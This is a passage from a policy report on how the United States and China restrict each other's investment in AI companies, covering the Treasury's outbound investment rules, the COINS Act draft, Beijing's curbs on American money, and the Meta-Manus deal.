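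A lower percentage threshold would bring in many harmless investors and still miss some important ones. An investor with a 1 percent stake who reads technical plans deserves more attention than one with 6 percent who reads only the annual accounts. New York could instead require developers to list any government-linked investor that has a board or observer seat, a veto or access to technical information, whatever the size of its stake. The act lets DIGIT add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, although a developer might argue in court that ownership has too little to do with safety. The Trump administration also wants a single federal AI law in place of separate state rules. Requiring disclosure of formal rights would also give investors a reason to rely on informal arrangements.

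## How do the United States and China restrict each other's capital in AI?

CFIUS and the disclosure laws cover foreign investment in American companies. Since January 2, 2025, the Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, banning some investments and requiring investors to report others. In 2026, Chinese regulators reportedly began telling AI startups to refuse American money unless they had permission to take it.

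### Why Washington restricts investment in China

The Treasury's case for restricting US investment in Chinese AI rests on the help that investors provide along with money. Paul Rosen, who ran investment security there when it issued the rules in 2024, mentioned "managerial assistance and access to investment and talent networks", according to Capacity Media's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips*. A startup backed by a well-known American venture firm can use the firm's reputation to hire engineers or attract its next investor.

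Chinese developers can arguably do without American capital. DeepSeek released the models that made it famous before it had any outside investors. It then raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, with Tencent as the largest outside investor, and about twice as much in a second round that autumn.

DeepSeek's founder also owned a hedge fund, but most startups have to find money elsewhere, and in China this has become harder. Tng and George (2026) of the data company PitchBook found in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* that early-stage investment in Chinese AI companies fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. American restrictions therefore probably matter least to the leading developers, the companies Washington worries about most.

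The restrictions may also deprive America of some knowledge. If Qiu's findings on American venture deals abroad hold for Chinese AI startups, American companies learn from these investments too.

### The rules in force

The U.S. outbound investment rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States (Dechert, *The Outbound Investment Net Widens*, 2026). They cover share purchases, loans that can be converted into shares, joint ventures and some fund investments. The target must have ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau and work on chips, quantum technology or AI. A developer with a parent company in the Cayman Islands is still covered if the parent's Chinese business accounts for most of its revenue or spending.

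For AI, the Treasury's regulations sort investments by what the target's systems are for and how much computing went into training them:

| The Chinese company develops an AI system that | American investors |
|---|---|
| is solely designed or intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train (10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences) | may not invest |
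| is designed partly for those uses, is intended for cyber security tools or for controlling robots, or took more than 10²³ operations to train | may invest but must notify the Treasury |
| meets none of these tests | may invest freely |

An investor in the second group has 30 days after the deal to send the notice. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not review deals one by one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. Investors have to work out for themselves which group a deal belongs to, and many developers do not publish how much computing power they used.

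The Treasury received about 100 notices in the first 21 months of its outbound investment program, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In October 2026 it announced its first penalty under the program, a $200,000 fine against the owner of the startup investor Plug and Play. A Chinese fund belonging to the group had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, and nobody had notified the Treasury. The investment itself was apparently legal. The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, according to The Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026).

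The rules have two main exceptions. Americans may buy publicly traded shares, including on foreign exchanges, if they get no more than the usual protections of a minority shareholder. An American limited partner in a foreign fund is also exempt if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use the partner's money for restricted deals. American funds must follow the rules regardless of who their limited partners are. Both exceptions fit the Treasury's reasoning, since someone who buys shares through a broker, for example, is unlikely to help the company hire engineers.

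The rules also apply to individuals. An American partner at a Hong Kong venture firm may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American firm, even if none of the money is American.

### The COINS Act and the Treasury's proposal

Until December 2025 the programme rested on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed as part of its annual defence bill, wrote it into law. The act extended the programme to cover supercomputing and hypersonic systems, as well as investment in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government. It requires final regulations by March 13, 2027, according to National Law Review (2026).

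The Treasury published its draft on October 22, 2026. It would replace all three groups for AI with a flat ban. Americans could not make a covered investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, however small or harmless the system, even if they sent a notice. The exceptions for listed shares and limited partners would remain.

The draft uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026 requires agencies to use that term in certain documents, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The term is misleading here because the definition includes ordinary applications that run on someone else's model.

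According to the Treasury, "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Developers can now improve a model with synthetic data and new post-training methods, so total computing power is a weaker indicator of what the model can do. The Treasury also finds it harder to separate military from civilian uses.

The point about computing is persuasive, because a company can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gain much of its ability at low cost. But this is a reason to look for a better test, or to require notice of every deal, and doesn't show that a maker of warehouse robots endangers American security. The COINS Act allows the Treasury to keep a notice-only group with technical limits, as National Law Review points out, so the flat ban is the Treasury's own choice. The ban would also end the notices on AI, which show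 officials deals they might otherwise miss.

The draft would be much easier for investors to apply, because they would no longer have to guess how much computing a developer had used. The Treasury has asked for alternatives that would serve the same purpose, and the comment period closes on December 7, 2026.

Some companies are hard to classify under these restrictions. In 2025 the Treasury asked the American venture firm Benchmark about its $75 million investment in Manus, which makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Mondaq's *Treasury's Latest Moves* (2025) describes two open questions in that case. It was unclear whether Manus developed AI at all, because it may have built its product on other companies' models. It was also unclear whether Manus was Chinese, because it had a Cayman parent and staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China.

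Under the draft, a company that "enhances or extends" another firm's model, for example by building an agent on it, would count as a developer. A company would count as Chinese if its managers ran it mainly from China, wherever it was registered.

Treasury's proposed rules would exempt past deals but cover later purchases in the same company unless the investor had already made a binding commitment, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026). An American fund with 5 percent of a Chinese startup could keep its shares but could not buy more in the next round to avoid dilution.

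### One fund, before and after a listing

A hypothetical Chinese developer makes office software and trained its largest model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. An American fund wants to invest in the developer, which plans to list in Hong Kong next year.

| What the American fund does | Current rules | Draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Buys $50 million of new shares before the listing | Allowed, with notice | Banned |
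| Commits $10 million to a new foreign fund that it expects to buy such shares, with no promise about how the fund will use the money | Allowed, with notice | Banned |
| Commits $2 million to the same foreign fund | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buys $50 million of shares on the Hong Kong exchange after the listing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buys the same listed shares and gets a board seat | Allowed, with notice | Banned |

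If the developer had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the current rules would already ban the deals that now need notice.

By the Treasury's reasoning, the listing matters because a fund that buys on the exchange pays its $50 million to whoever sold the shares, and the developer may never hear from the fund. The developer can still benefit indirectly, because American demand raises the share price, which lets it raise more cash from each new share. MiniMax sold new shares six months after it listed. The draft would therefore give American funds a reason to wait for a listing and Chinese developers a reason to list early.

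### China's limits on American money

The Chinese government worries that American investors will gain a hold over sensitive technology. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that regulators, including the national planning agency, had told several private technology companies to reject American investment unless the government approved it. The companies included Moonshot and StepFun, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. ByteDance was reportedly told not to let shareholders sell existing shares to Americans without clearance.

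The report relies on unnamed sources, and neither the regulators nor the companies commented at the time. If it is accurate, American investors need permission but might get it. The restriction would then be looser than the Treasury's draft but less predictable, because investors cannot look up the criteria. The reported instructions concern private deals and would not stop Americans from buying shares on the Hong Kong exchange.

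Chinese regulators have also put pressure on the offshore holding companies through which foreigners usually invest. Reuters reported in March 2026 that China's securities regulator had told some companies with offshore parents to move back to China before listing in Hong Kong. The regulator's stated objections were opaque ownership and a higher risk of rule-breaking, according to *红筹架构迎严监管* (2026), a law-firm article. The article interprets this as a demand that companies justify the structure case by case, not as a general ban. The regulator's decision in June to let Momenta, a self-driving company with an offshore parent, proceed with a Hong Kong listing supports that interpretation (Qi, 2026, *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*).

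To unwind an offshore structure, the offshore parent usually buys back its investors' shares. The investors spend the money on matching stakes in the Chinese company, and the group then closes the offshore companies. The process takes six to twelve months and may make it harder to raise foreign money afterwards, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*.

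StepFun finished unwinding its structure in late April 2026. Moonshot was still undecided that month, but by November it was dissolving its Cayman parent, according to Seyfferth's *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* (2026).

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, the company that the Treasury had asked Benchmark about, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after Benchmark invested. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, and the deal closed early in 2026. Chinese regulators began a review in January, and in March they stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In April China's planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the sale, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

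Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products, so many observers expected the order to be hard to carry out. But early investors, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy Manus back for the same $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was independent again by September. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and press reports valued it at $4 billion, twice Meta's offer, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026).

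The Treasury had asked whether Manus was Chinese despite its Cayman parent, and Beijing treated it as Chinese even after it moved to Singapore. Beijing had practical as well as legal power over the company because two founders were in China when it acted. Other founders who hope to sell to an American company have reason to be more careful about where they live, or to give up on such a sale.

### Do the rules push companies towards state funds?

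If American money becomes harder to get, Chinese startups might take more from their own government. The investment data seem to fit this. Tng and George report that deals with a foreign investor made up 9 to 10 percent of Chinese AI venture funding at their peak between 2018 and 2021, but 3.7 percent in 2023. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025.

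The timing fits less well, because foreign participation was lowest in 2023, before the American rules took effect, and had recovered to 7.1 percent by 2025, the first year of the rules. The August 2023 executive order behind the rules may have deterred some investors early, but most of that year had passed by then. Government investment had already been growing since the guidance fund boom.

Foreign withdrawal is too small to explain the shortage of funding for Chinese AI. Total funding fell by $12.8 billion, from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $10.5 billion in 2025. If foreign investors took part in 10 percent of the 2021 total, the value of the deals they joined fell from about $2.3 billion to $0.7 billion. That drop of about $1.6 billion would be about an eighth of the total decline.

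These figures are rough, however, and can be too high or too low. PitchBook counts the full value of a deal even if the foreign investor supplied only a small part of it. One large deal can also swing the share, which jumped to 21.6 percent in early 2026 on about eight deals. The database also lists a $700 million investment in DeepSeek in August 2025, when DeepSeek had no outside investors, and counts an electric car maker as an AI company.

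Other foreign money is missing from the count. Foreign investors took part in less than 3 percent of PitchBook's 1,013 deals in 2025, or about 30 at most, yet Americans alone sent the Treasury notices at a rate of nearly 60 a year. Some of those notices concerned chips, and several investors may have reported the same deal, which could explain part of the gap. But a database would probably also record the Plug and Play fund that invested in Noematrix as a Chinese investor. HongShan (HSG), which split from the American firm Sequoia in 2023, also looks like a Chinese investor, but American pension funds and endowments have long supplied money to venture funds that invest in China.

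The evidence from individual companies is mixed. Moonshot comes closest to the expected pattern, because two state investors joined its funding round a month after regulators reportedly told it to refuse American money, though the investors had probably been negotiating for longer than that. No government fund appears among the named investors in Manus's October round.

Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that StepFun chose to move its ownership back to China because it already had so much state backing (The Standard, *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, 2026). It then raised a reported $2.5 billion from investors that included Chinese electronics companies and the Hong Kong government's investment company (The Standard, *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round*, 2026).

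China's policy may therefore matter more than America's. When a company moves its ownership onshore, state funds can easily buy in with yuan, while foreign funds lose the offshore parent they usually invested in. The effect would be strongest among young companies, which have the fewest other sources of money and are the ones China's new national venture fund is meant to support.

A comparison with biotechnology could help separate the effects of Chinese pressure from those of American rules. Chinese regulators have pressed companies in many industries to give up offshore parents, but the American rules have not so far covered biotechnology. If AI startups turned to state funds faster than biotechnology startups did after January 2025, the American rules would be one plausible reason and Beijing's growing enthusiasm for AI another. Researchers have only a short period to study, because the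 Treasury's draft would ban most private American investment in Chinese biotechnology too.
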